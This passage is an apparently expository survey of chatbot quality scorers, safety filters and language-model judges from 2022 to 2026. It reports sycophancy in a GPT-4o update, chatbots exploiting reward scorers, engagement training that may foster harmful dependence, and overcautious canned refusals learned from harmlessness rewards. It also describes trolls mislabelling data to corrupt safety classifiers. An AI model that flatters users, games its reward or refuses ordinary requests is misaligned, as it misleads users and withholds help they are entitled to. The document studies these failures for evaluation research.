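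## Quality scores and safety filters in deployed chatbots, 2022–2025

The scorers in the 2021 competition rated replies that chatbots had already given. A scorer can also help choose which reply a user sees, or help train the chatbot to write better ones, and its mistakes then affect what users see. Google, Meta and the app developer Chai Research tried these uses in 2022 and 2023, with different labels. Google paid people to rate replies, Meta also collected reactions from the public, and Chai mainly recorded whether users kept talking.

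### LaMDA rates its own replies

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google research chatbot in which one language model both writes candidate replies and rates them. After writing a reply, the model receives the name of a quality, such as "sensible" or "unsafe", and predicts the rating people would give. Each rating takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply. The two-stage systems of 2020 needed a second model to rate replies.

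To collect quality ratings, crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and five others judged whether each reply was sensible, specific to the conversation and interesting. The paper gives the number of messages as 121,000 in one place and 61,000 in another. A reply that was not sensible automatically counted as not specific, and one that was not specific counted as not interesting. For safety ratings, crowdworkers held another 8,000 conversations with 48,000 messages. These included ordinary chats, conversations that touched on sensitive subjects and deliberate attempts to provoke the chatbot. Three crowdworkers checked each reply against a list of safety objectives.

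LaMDA drops any candidate whose predicted safety is below a threshold. It then ranks the others by this score and sends the highest:

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose a user has just taken up rock climbing and the safety threshold is 0.8. With invented probabilities, four candidates might score as follows:

| Candidate reply | P(safe) | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
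|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nice!" | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 3.04 |
| "Did you start indoors or on real rock?" | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 3.95 |
| "The last person who told me that now lives on a ledge." | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 3.54 |
| "Try it without a rope. You'll never feel more alive." | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 4.51 |

The threshold removes the last reply, so LaMDA outputs the question about indoor climbing. If all three qualities had equal weight, the joke would outscore the question, 2.10 to 2.05. If P(safe) were another term in the sum instead of a threshold, the dangerous advice would score highest, 5.01 to 4.93, because its other qualities would make up for the risk.

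Human raters judged the largest version of LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, before and after this training:

| | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% | 88.0% |
| After | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% | 94.6% |

Using the rated data reduced the share of unsafe replies from 12% to 5.4%. Increasing the model's size from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters without that data reduced the share much less, from 15.2% to 12%.

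Quality and safety improved together, but the safety filter may still have lowered quality. Thoppilan and colleagues introduced the filter and the quality ranking at the same time, so a gain from the ranking could have hidden a loss from the filter. They also measured quality on short, ordinary conversations and safety on provocative ones, so the quality ratings are weak evidence of how well LaMDA discussed sensitive subjects. The researchers add that their safety ratings miss harm that develops slowly, such as a user coming to depend on the chatbot.

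### What the public's ratings were worth

In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes the chatbot as a two-stage system with a safety classifier and a list of keywords. Its predecessor had used "baked-in" safety, which is trained into the model itself, but the developers went back to a separate classifier because of Xu and colleagues' 2020 results. Users could give any reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and choose a reason for a thumbs-down.

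Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 of these conversations and used them to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x (BB3x). They counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of the conversations met this threshold. A small trial before the launch, with users recruited through an advertisement, had attracted much less hostility. The researchers attributed the difference partly to press and social media attention, so the rate of abuse on one website may be a poor guide to the rate on another.

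Users reacted to about 4.5% of the chatbot's messages. To check these reactions, the researchers sampled messages of every kind and had three crowdworkers judge each one.

| Users' reaction | Messages crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| None | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 38.4% |

A thumbs-up added little information because most messages were good. A thumbs-down was more informative, but crowdworkers approved of nearly half the messages that users had reported as inappropriate. Users reported only 0.1% of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate, while crowdworkers judged 1.1% to be inappropriate, so user reports could have identified at most a tenth of them.

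The researchers then trained a quality scorer to predict whether a message was good. It was right 80.7% of the time when trained on about 94,000 public reactions, and 88.8% of the time when trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels. Training on both raised accuracy only to 89.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworker labels, because crowdworkers also labelled the test messages.

### Telling helpers from trolls

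Some members of the public may deliberately mislabel messages. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, measured how much this could harm a safety classifier. They took 200 messages from Dinan and colleagues' collections and divided them among imaginary users, about ten messages each. "Helpers" labelled every message correctly as safe or unsafe, while "trolls" gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A classifier trained only on helpers' labels had an error rate of 4%, compared with 31% when half the users were trolls.

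The best defence against these trolls worked in four steps:

1. Split the messages into several parts. For each part, train a classifier on the others and use it to predict the labels.
2. Count how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions, and discard everything from users who disagree too often.
3. Among the remaining users, discard individual messages whose labels disagree with the predictions.
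4. Train the final classifier on what is left.

Looking at each user's whole record cut the error rate to 12%, compared with 19% when messages were checked one at a time without considering who had labelled them. A single disagreement between the classifier and a user may be the classifier's mistake, but repeated disagreements are a reason to suspect the user. If the classifier in step 1 is right 70% of the time, it will disagree with about three of a helper's ten labels and about six of a troll's.

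The method failed against "gaslight" trolls, who sent only subtly worded unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. The error rate was 28% with the defence and 21% without it. Ju and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind.

Filtering out suspicious users helped much less with BlenderBot 3's real feedback than with simulated users. Xu and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of the quality scorer trained on public reactions only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Real users were probably more honest than the simulated ones. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 50% of the messages that users had reported as inappropriate, compared with 44% in other conversations. That gap should have been wider if trolls had supplied most of the false reports, so carelessness and differences of opinion are more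 likely to explain most of the bad labels.

### A new filter and fewer canned replies

Xu and colleagues also retrained the safety classifier with labelled messages from the public website. The table gives F1 for the unsafe class, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | Original classifier | Updated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 conversations | 51.4 | 98.4 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 80.5 | 80.5 |
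| Wikipedia comments | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| Dinan and colleagues' ordinary messages | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Dinan and colleagues' adversarial messages | 86.2 | 78.7 |

The gain on BlenderBot 3 conversations is partly due to how the test examples were selected, because the original classifier had already let these unsafe replies through. The zeros in Dinan and colleagues' tests have a similar explanation. The updated score is also surprisingly close to perfect, given how often people disagreed about these messages.

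Xu and colleagues conclude that performance on the older datasets was unaffected, but a drop of 7.5 points on adversarial messages is substantial. An update that suits ordinary users may make it easier for determined users to fool the filter.

The researchers also wanted the chatbot itself to write safe replies, so that the filter would rarely be needed. They tried several kinds of extra training on a smaller version with 3 billion parameters, which had already been trained on replies that the quality scorer had labelled good or bad.

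| Extra safety training | Replies scored as good | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| Discourage known unsafe replies | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| Replace unsafe replies with one canned line | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| Replace them with varied canned lines | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| Use varied lines, and discourage them in safe conversations | 90.4% | 99.6% |

Discouraging unsafe replies often made the chatbot incoherent, probably because it had too few examples of what to say instead. When the researchers taught it one canned line about a "sensitive subject," it used the line in harmless conversations too. They therefore varied the wording and had the replies mention something from the user's latest message.

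This helped, but the chatbot still used the canned lines too often. In the last version, the researchers added examples of a canned line following a harmless message and marked them as bad. They trained on these with Cringe loss, which makes the words of a bad reply less likely than other words the model might have chosen. The chatbot then kept its safety gains without losing quality.

However, automatic scorers produced both columns. The updated safety classifier selected the unsafe replies for training and also graded the results. The 2020 tests of baked-in safety had a milder form of this problem. A canned reply also counts as safe, so a score of 99.6% does not mean that the chatbot handled hostile users well.

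The first row shows that training a chatbot on quality scores alone can make it less safe. After this training, the share of replies scored as good rose from 83.3% to 90.4%, but the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The quality scorer had been trained on safety data as well as general ratings, but its single score also covered many other faults.

Xu and colleagues used both the quality scorer and the updated safety classifier to decide which replies to encourage in the full-sized BB3x. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. These replies came from conversations that were already safe, so the drop in inappropriate replies probably reflects only a few cases. On the public website, BB3x received a thumbs-up for 3.47% of its messages, compared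 with 2.12% for BlenderBot 3.

### Scorers trained to keep users talking

Chai Research runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained scorers on labels drawn from the behavior of the app's users, whereas Gao and colleagues had earlier trained DialogRPT on popularity data from Reddit.

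The main label was whether the user continued the conversation. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. In a conversation with ten chatbot replies, the first eight would be positive examples and the last two negative. Another label was whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply. A third came from star ratings, but 84% of ratings were four stars, the maximum. A scorer trained to predict four-star replies had no clear effect on conversation length.

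The chatbot wrote four replies, ran the scorer on each, and sent the one with the highest score. Choosing from 16 replies lengthened conversations further but required more computing. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

The researchers tested three scorers for 30 days, each on a separate group of new users, and compared them with the same chatbot without a scorer. Retention is the share of users still using the app on day 30.

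| What the scorer predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a rise of 30% could mean that 13% of users stayed instead of 10%. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The scorer that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so people do not necessarily want to repeat a long conversation. Some less important results in the paper are still "X%" placeholders, but its live tests with users are better evidence of engagement than raters' opinions of someone else's chat.

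Irvine and colleagues report no measure of harm. The label is the same whether a person keeps writing because the chatbot is funny, because it has upset them, or because it has encouraged an obsession. This does not show that Chai's scorers made harmful replies more common, but the researchers could have checked by having people or a safety classifier review replies from each group. LaMDA's developers had avoided part of the labeling problem by rating how interesting a reply was, separately from whether it kept the user talking.

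### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic studied the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers talked to a chatbot that offered two replies at each turn. Some asked for help with everyday tasks and chose the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train preference models, which learn from comparisons to score the quality of replies.

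A scorer trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance (50%) at picking the less harmful of two replies, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. If someone asks for help robbing a bank, a helpfulness scorer will tend to prefer a detailed plan to a refusal. A harmlessness scorer may prefer a refusal even when someone asks for help with a tax form.

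Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness data largely solved this for big models. Bai and colleagues varied the mixture in steps of 10% and found that larger scorers did well on both tasks across a wide range. In a related test that gave harmlessness ten times its usual weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% for the largest (52 billion). They suggest that larger models may be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, and can then apply the right standard to each.

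A chatbot trained with a good scorer could still give poor replies. Bai and colleagues used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a chatbot more likely to write replies that score well. Many early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. "I can't answer that" is enough to get a high harmlessness score, and it is much easier to learn than a useful answer. The training data made this worse because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply at each turn, which left few examples of an excellent response to a harmful request, such as explaining the danger and trying to change the person's mind.

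The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on more requests for ordinary help. BB3x's developers had to correct a similar overuse of canned lines. Some later safety classifiers flag too many harmless messages.

Bai and colleagues also tested the effect of training a chatbot on a scorer for too long. They split their data in half, trained one scorer on each half, and used only the first to train the chatbot. The two scorers gave the chatbot similar scores at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the first scorer's were higher, because the chatbot had begun to produce responses that the first scorer overrated.

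### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because it made the model too agreeable. After the update, released on 24 and 25 April, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

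OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the chatbot's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings have a weight of w and the main reward has the rest, the totals are:

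honest reply = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering reply = 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest reply wins as long as w is below one-third. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the main reward still prefers honesty.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". Asking users whether they liked the model could not have revealed the problem, since people often like being flattered. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback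 and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's explanation is an early account of its own mistake, and the company made several changes at once, so the account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked flattery through every saved stage of several openly documented training processes and found that it arose mainly while models were learning to predict text and imitate example answers, before any training on people's preferences. This does not rule out OpenAI's explanation, because a tendency that begins early can still grow when a developer rewards it later.

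Flattery tests may also miss some problems. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that training on user feedback had little effect on models' scores in standard flattery tests. Those tests check, for example, whether a model praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it. A chatbot could pass them and still encourage someone's bad decision over a long conversation.

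### Engagement and harm in 2026

Developers have continued to train chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger whose engagement rose over nine months of updates. In one update, the scorer preferred the new version in 70.7% of comparisons but real engagement fell, as one would expect from Bai and colleagues' experiment. The developers now recommend keeping that figure below 65%. This rule helps detect a chatbot that is exploiting its scorer, but not one that keeps people talking in a harmful way, because engagement would then rise as intended.

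*Position* (2026) argues that the problem is judging one session at a time. Agreement and reassurance get good ratings because they feel supportive in the moment, but developers rarely measure how users are doing weeks later. The paper presents an argument and reported cases, including a user who neglected sleep and food during days of continuous conversation, but no experiment comparing training methods.

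Outsiders have trouble testing the argument because companies seldom disclose what they reward in training. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) tries to address this by applying inverse reinforcement learning to transcripts of people confiding in companion chatbots. This method infers the reward that would best explain a chatbot's replies. It can show that a chatbot behaves as if agreement were its goal, but cannot prove that its developer trained it that way.

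*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tests companion chatbots over whole conversations with simulated users, since checks of single messages can miss harm that builds up gradually. The researchers propose using their harm classifier as a reward in training, to penalize a chatbot for encouraging self-harm or restricted eating, for example. This would add a measure of harm, which Chai's scorers lack, but a chatbot can learn to exploit a harm classifier just as it can learn to exploit a quality scorer.

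## Large language models as judges of conversation, 2023–2026

Until 2023, developers who wanted to score a new quality usually had to train a new scorer or adapt an old one. Since then, they have been able to describe the quality in ordinary language and ask a large language model to rate a conversation for it. Researchers call such a model a language-model judge. The first judges did better than earlier scorers on most standard tests, but those tests contained replies from old and mostly weak chatbots.

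### How a prompted judge works

*LLM-Eval* (Lin and Chen, 2023) uses a single prompt to score all the chosen qualities of a reply. The prompt lists the qualities and the range of scores, followed by the conversation so far and the reply to rate, and the model writes a number for each quality. In the paper's example, one speaker says that their cat likes cream and the other warns against giving it too much. The reply is "Don't worry, I only give a little bit as a treat." It scores 3.0 out of 5 for appropriateness, 2.5 for content, 4.0 for grammar and 2.0 for relevance. The relevance score looks too low, since the reply answers the warning directly.

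Reading the score from the model's text has two drawbacks, according to Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*. Models tend to write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, and they often give most replies the same number, such as 3. Many replies then tie. G-Eval instead uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible score:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is a possible score, such as 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and p(sᵢ) is its probability. Suppose the model gives a score of 3 a probability of 0.6 for each of two replies. For the first reply, it gives 4 a probability of 0.3 and 2 a probability of 0.1, so the weighted score is 3.2. For the second, it gives 4 a probability of 0.1 and 2 a probability of 0.3, so the weighted score is 2.8. Both replies would get a 3 if the developer used only the most likely score in the model's text output.

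GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by running each prompt 20 times and counting how often each score came up. They also had the model write evaluation steps from a short definition of the quality being scored, and included those steps in the prompt. On a test with news summaries, weighting scores by probability raised the Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. Leaving out the evaluation steps lowered GPT-4's correlation to 0.500. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 made a larger difference than either refinement.

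### The first results on conversation

Lin and Chen mostly used Claude 1.3, an early model from Anthropic. On the hidden test sets from the 2021 competition, its average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.378. Lin and Chen list the winning team's scorer, MME-CRS, at 0.310. Adding a human-written reference reply to the prompt lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.369. On the FED conversations, LLM-Eval reached 0.509 for single replies and 0.714 for whole conversations. The original FED method, which used a much smaller language model, reached 0.209 and 0.443.

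LLM-Eval was unreliable on conversations from the 2020 competition, DSTC9, where its correlation with human ratings was between 0.165 and 0.186, depending on the scoring range. The trained scorers that Lin and Chen tested there did no better.

G-Eval's average correlation with the human Topical-Chat ratings collected for USR was 0.588 using GPT-4 and 0.585 using GPT-3.5, compared with 0.403 for USR. Liu and colleagues take the similar GPT results as a sign that the test was relatively easy. But both correlations are well below 1, so noise in the human ratings may also have limited them.

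### Other languages and other wordings

The next competition, DSTC11 in 2023, tested whether scorers worked in Spanish and Chinese as well as English, and on paraphrased English. Its test data included conversations with ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and BlenderBot 3. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* reports that agreement between crowdworkers' ratings was close to random unless the organisers used a pool of workers they already knew.

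The table shows average Spearman correlations for single replies in the multilingual test. The baseline was a multilingual version of Deep AM-FM, the simple scorer from the 2021 competition.

| Entry | English | Chinese | Spanish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 4 | 0.482 | 0.394 | 0.589 | 0.488 |
| Team 7 | 0.221 | 0.311 | 0.564 | 0.366 |
| Team 5 | 0.370 | 0.070 | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Baseline | 0.294 | 0.075 | 0.183 | 0.184 |
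| Team 2 | 0.147 | 0.105 | 0.081 | 0.111 |

Team 4's system, DialEvalML, combined a prompted judge with older kinds of scorers. GPT-3.5-turbo rated each quality, while several models based on XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, measured things such as whether the reply followed from the conversation. The team weighted these scores using conversations people had already rated. It found that adding more machine-translated training data made its models worse, so it kept only the best translations.

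Team 4 also won on whole conversations, averaging 0.685 against the baseline's 0.505. The Spanish part of that test had only three conversations, and both entries scored 0.808 on it. Without this noisy Spanish result, which greatly inflated the baseline's average, the averages are 0.624 and 0.353.

Paraphrasing did little to lower Team 4's correlation for single replies, which was 0.489 on the paraphrased English replies and 0.482 on the English replies in the multilingual test. The two sets of replies came largely from the same conversations. For whole conversations, the baseline had a higher correlation than Team 4 (0.480 versus 0.303). That test had only 59 conversations, so each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.25, and the difference may be due to chance.

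Team 6 also used prompted models and came second on the paraphrased replies with 0.419. Its language model gave nearly every reply the same score for grammar, so the team submitted random numbers instead. This was an early sign that some of the qualities tested no longer separated good replies from bad ones.

### Old chatbots in the test sets

In *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024) argue that the usual test sets had become misleading. Most replies in them came from chatbots that made obvious mistakes. In one FED conversation, a user asks what kind of service someone provides to clients, and the chatbot Mitsuku replies "Is there only one?" A judge can get a good correlation by catching replies like that, even if it misses a contradiction in a fluent answer. Raters were also asked about fluency and relevance, which newer chatbots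 rarely get wrong, and nearly all the conversations were in English.

To see how judges handled more recent text, the researchers took 100 short conversations from SODA, a dataset in which GPT-3.5 wrote both sides. Three members of their laboratory rated each conversation. They found no fluency problems, but some conversations contained contradictions or lacked common sense.

| Judge | Coherence | Common sense | Overall |
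|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with G-Eval's method | 0.175 | 0.435 | 0.379 |
| GPT-4 with LLM-Eval's prompt | 0.249 | 0.405 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 with the raters' own guidelines | 0.166 | 0.344 | 0.378 |
| Llama-3-70B with the raters' own guidelines | 0.272 | 0.021 | 0.212 |

The figures are correlations with the human ratings. Changing the prompt made almost no difference to GPT-4's overall result, which was well below G-Eval's 0.588 on Topical-Chat. Some of that drop may be statistical, because most of the SODA conversations were good and therefore hard to rank.

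### Training small judges on GPT-4's labels

The same researchers then built a larger resource, *Soda-Eval* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024), by having GPT-4 assess more than 120,000 replies in 10,000 conversations from SODA. For each reply, GPT-4 first listed any faults, such as a contradiction or needless repetition, and then gave a score from 1 to 5. This cost about one cent per reply, compared with an estimated 30 cents for a person. GPT-4 found no fault in about three-quarters of the replies.

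People who checked samples of this work accepted, on average, 86% of GPT-4's decisions about faults. Five people also scored 100 replies, and GPT-4's scores correlated with their average at 0.730. Individual raters' scores correlated with the same average at 0.746, though that figure is slightly inflated because the average includes each rater's own score.

This is far better than the 0.38 from the earlier SODA experiment, but the two papers differ in too many ways to say why. The later paper scored single replies instead of whole conversations, averaged scores from more raters and had GPT-4 explain its reasoning first. Mendonça and colleagues say that explaining first helped in their initial experiments.

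The raters then saw GPT-4's list of faults, but not its scores, and could change their ratings. The correlation between GPT-4's scores and their ratings rose from 0.730 to 0.825. They changed ratings only for replies where GPT-4 had listed a fault, and most changes lowered the rating. The list may have alerted raters to real mistakes they had overlooked, or it may have led them to penalize minor faults. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so 0.730 is the safer figure.

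The researchers then trained small open models to reproduce GPT-4's assessments. The table gives Spearman correlations before and after this training. The first column compares each judge with GPT-4, and the other two compare it with people.

| Judge | GPT-4's scores on SODA | FED replies | DSTC10 Topical-Chat replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.297 → 0.594 | 0.449 → 0.491 | 0.331 → 0.355 |
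| Llama-3-8B | 0.305 → 0.524 | 0.504 → 0.450 | 0.308 → 0.348 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, no extra training | – | 0.586 | 0.406 |

Phi-3-mini's agreement with GPT-4 doubled, but its agreement with people on other data rose only slightly, and Llama-3-8B got worse on the FED replies. The small models seem to have learned GPT-4's standards for this dataset more than a general ability to judge conversation. But the tests on other data have the faults described above, so they may understate what the models learned about subtler mistakes.

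### DSTC12: judging conversations that users had rated themselves

For the 2025 competition, DSTC12, Mendonça and colleagues had students talk to a chatbot for about 15 turns and then rate their own conversation on ten qualities. The test set had 120 conversations from late 2024 between only six students and six chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-Nemo and Cohere's Command R+. The topics included finding an apartment, asking for help with late homework, and something that was bothering the student.

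Entrants could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, because the organisers wanted efficient methods and not just prompts for the largest commercial models. Two teams entered. Team 1 submitted four systems, including prompted models, scorers trained on human ratings, and a hybrid that rated each quality with whichever of these had done better on it in earlier data. Team 2 prompted Qwen2.5-7B with a description of what each score level meant. The organisers' baseline was Llama-3-8B with a simple prompt.

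| Quality | Baseline | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.065 | −0.079 | −0.118 |
| Trust | −0.112 | 0.007 | 0.241 |
| Skill | −0.096 | −0.225 | −0.109 |
| Talent | 0.096 | 0.053 | 0.087 |
| Capability | 0.068 | 0.128 | 0.172 |
| Relevance | 0.234 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Non-repetition | 0.385 | 0.107 | 0.222 |
| Proactivity | −0.025 | −0.146 | 0.019 |
| Curiosity | 0.225 | 0.369 | 0.006 |
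| Overall | 0.377 | 0.310 | 0.312 |
| Official average, ignoring minus signs | 0.168 | 0.150 | 0.136 |
| Average with minus signs | 0.122 | 0.060 | 0.090 |

The baseline ranked first. The official ranking ignored the minus signs on correlations, so a judge gained credit even when it put conversations in the wrong order. Almost a third of Team 1's total came from qualities on which its correlation was negative. With the signs restored, the baseline remains first, but Team 2 moves ahead of Team 1.

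The organisers suggest that some entrants may have scored a quality in reverse, for example by giving a high number to a repetitive chatbot. That could happen with repetition, but it is unlikely to explain the results for skill, where all three entries, including the organisers' own, had negative correlations.

None of these differences is very reliable. With 120 conversations, a correlation needs an absolute value of at least about 0.18 to differ significantly from zero. Only ten of the 30 in the table reach that level, although the organisers describe most of them as significant. The baseline's lead also depends on relevance and non-repetition. Without those two qualities, its signed average is 0.075 and Team 2's is 0.076.

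The prompt probably made the baseline less accurate, because its criteria sometimes differed from the questions the students had answered. For curiosity, students said how much the chatbot had tried to get to know them, while the baseline was told to judge whether the chatbot explored the topic further. For proactivity, students judged whether the chatbot moved the conversation along different topics, while the baseline was told to judge whether it anticipated the user's needs. The prompt also defined both skill and talent as accurate and relevant information.

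### Every judge favoured Mistral

The organisers found it strange that every automatic method rated Mistral's chatbot highly relative to the others, while the students ranked it significantly lower. They think this is probably why correlations fell so much between the development data and the test.

Misjudging a single chatbot can lower the correlation that much. Suppose each of the six chatbots had 20 conversations, and a judge ranked the 100 that didn't involve Mistral in perfect order. If people put all 20 Mistral conversations at the bottom and the judge put them at the top, the Spearman correlation over all 120 would be only 0.17. The real case was surely less extreme, but a developer choosing between chatbots would care about this kind of error.

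### Newer judges and outside raters

Larger and newer judges have done much better in some recent studies. *MultiTalk* (2026) tested two mid-sized open models as judges of spoken conversations with several participants, using 20 samples from each of five speech models. Scores from Gemma-4-31B had a Spearman correlation of 0.898 with human ratings, and those from Qwen3.5-27B had a correlation of 0.846. If some of the speech models were much better than others, a judge could get a high correlation largely by distinguishing the better models from the worse ones.

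For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people read 175 pairs of conversations in which a chatbot helped a user complete a task, and chose the conversation in each pair that would satisfy the user more. They agreed with two LLM judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, 59.0% of the time on average, but with each other only 47.4% of the time. Ties explain part of the disagreement with the judges. People called a tie in 22% of ratings, while Gemma 4 did so in 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini in 7.4%. A judge that never calls a tie could match people at most 78% of the time, so when a person picked a winner, the judges agreed in roughly three-quarters of cases.

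*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5, to compare the quality of replies in long conversations. GPT-5 agreed with one of the paper's authors on quality in 74 of 80 cases. That agreement is high, but a single rater who works on the project is a weak check.

The correlation between LLM judges and experts still varies with the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies in which it ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with open-ended counselling among the tasks at the lower end.

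Language models also have trouble judging some of the qualities that matter most in casual conversation. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025), in *MEDAL*, had language models play users from different countries and talk to eight open chatbots in six languages. Linguists and computational linguists then labelled 100 conversations per language. Models that reason at length before answering were consistently better judges than other models, but even they often failed to detect irrelevant replies or a lack of empathy or common sense.

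The test may overstate some judges' accuracy. The researchers used GPT-4.1's labels to choose a balanced set of faults for people to check. Faults that GPT-4.1 tends to miss are therefore probably rarer in the test than in the source conversations, and other judges may miss the same ones.

### What users thought of their own conversations

The raters in the *MultiTalk* and task-oriented studies judged conversations they had not taken part in. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead compared language-model judges with users' ratings of the replies they had received. Ninety people, many of them students, asked a chatbot in Chinese for help with planning recipes, gifts or trips, or with learning a skill, and rated 6,474 replies from 1 to 5.

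The main tests used Qwen3-8B, a small model. Its Spearman correlation with users' ratings was between 0.110 and 0.158 under five prompting methods that gave it no information about the user. The researchers then gave it a "memory" of each user, generated with another prompt from that person's ratings on other kinds of task. The memory described how generously the person usually rated, what separated a 3 from a 4 or a 4 from a 5 for them, and what format they liked. Together with a correction to the scores, it raised the correlation to 0.372.

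Much of that gain may come from knowing how generously each user scores. A method that reused the same user's score for a similar earlier reply reached 0.353 without judging the new reply. But the judge with a memory was better at finding replies that users disliked, with an F1 of 0.366 against 0.236.

Stronger models helped somewhat. On a subset of 20 users, Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Qwen3-8B scored 0.071 without the memory and 0.337 with both the memory and the correction. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.420 with both. The researchers did not test a larger GPT model as a judge, and the best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger, so these figures are not an upper limit on a judge's performance.

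The difference between users and outside raters is not the only possible reason for the gap between 0.16 here and 0.90 in *MultiTalk*. The judge in *MultiTalk* was also about four times as large, and the conversations were of a different kind. But however well a model judges text, it cannot detect from the text that one user gives a 5 to anything adequate while another never goes above 4.

### Known biases and attempts to correct them

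Language models used as judges can favour text written by language models. Liu and colleagues tested this with news summaries, some by professional writers and some by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores even when people preferred the human-written ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may apply the same criteria for quality when writing and judging. They also note that people hardly agreed with one another about these summaries (an alpha of 0.07), so the human preferences were not a reliable standard.

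A common precaution is to use a judge from a different company than the chatbot's, but this does not always prevent bias. DSTC12's entrants used models such as Llama and Qwen, yet all of them overrated Mistral. When both judges in the task-oriented study chose the same winner, people who also chose a winner agreed with them 83% of the time. But two judges can share a bias, so their agreement is not independent confirmation that they are right.

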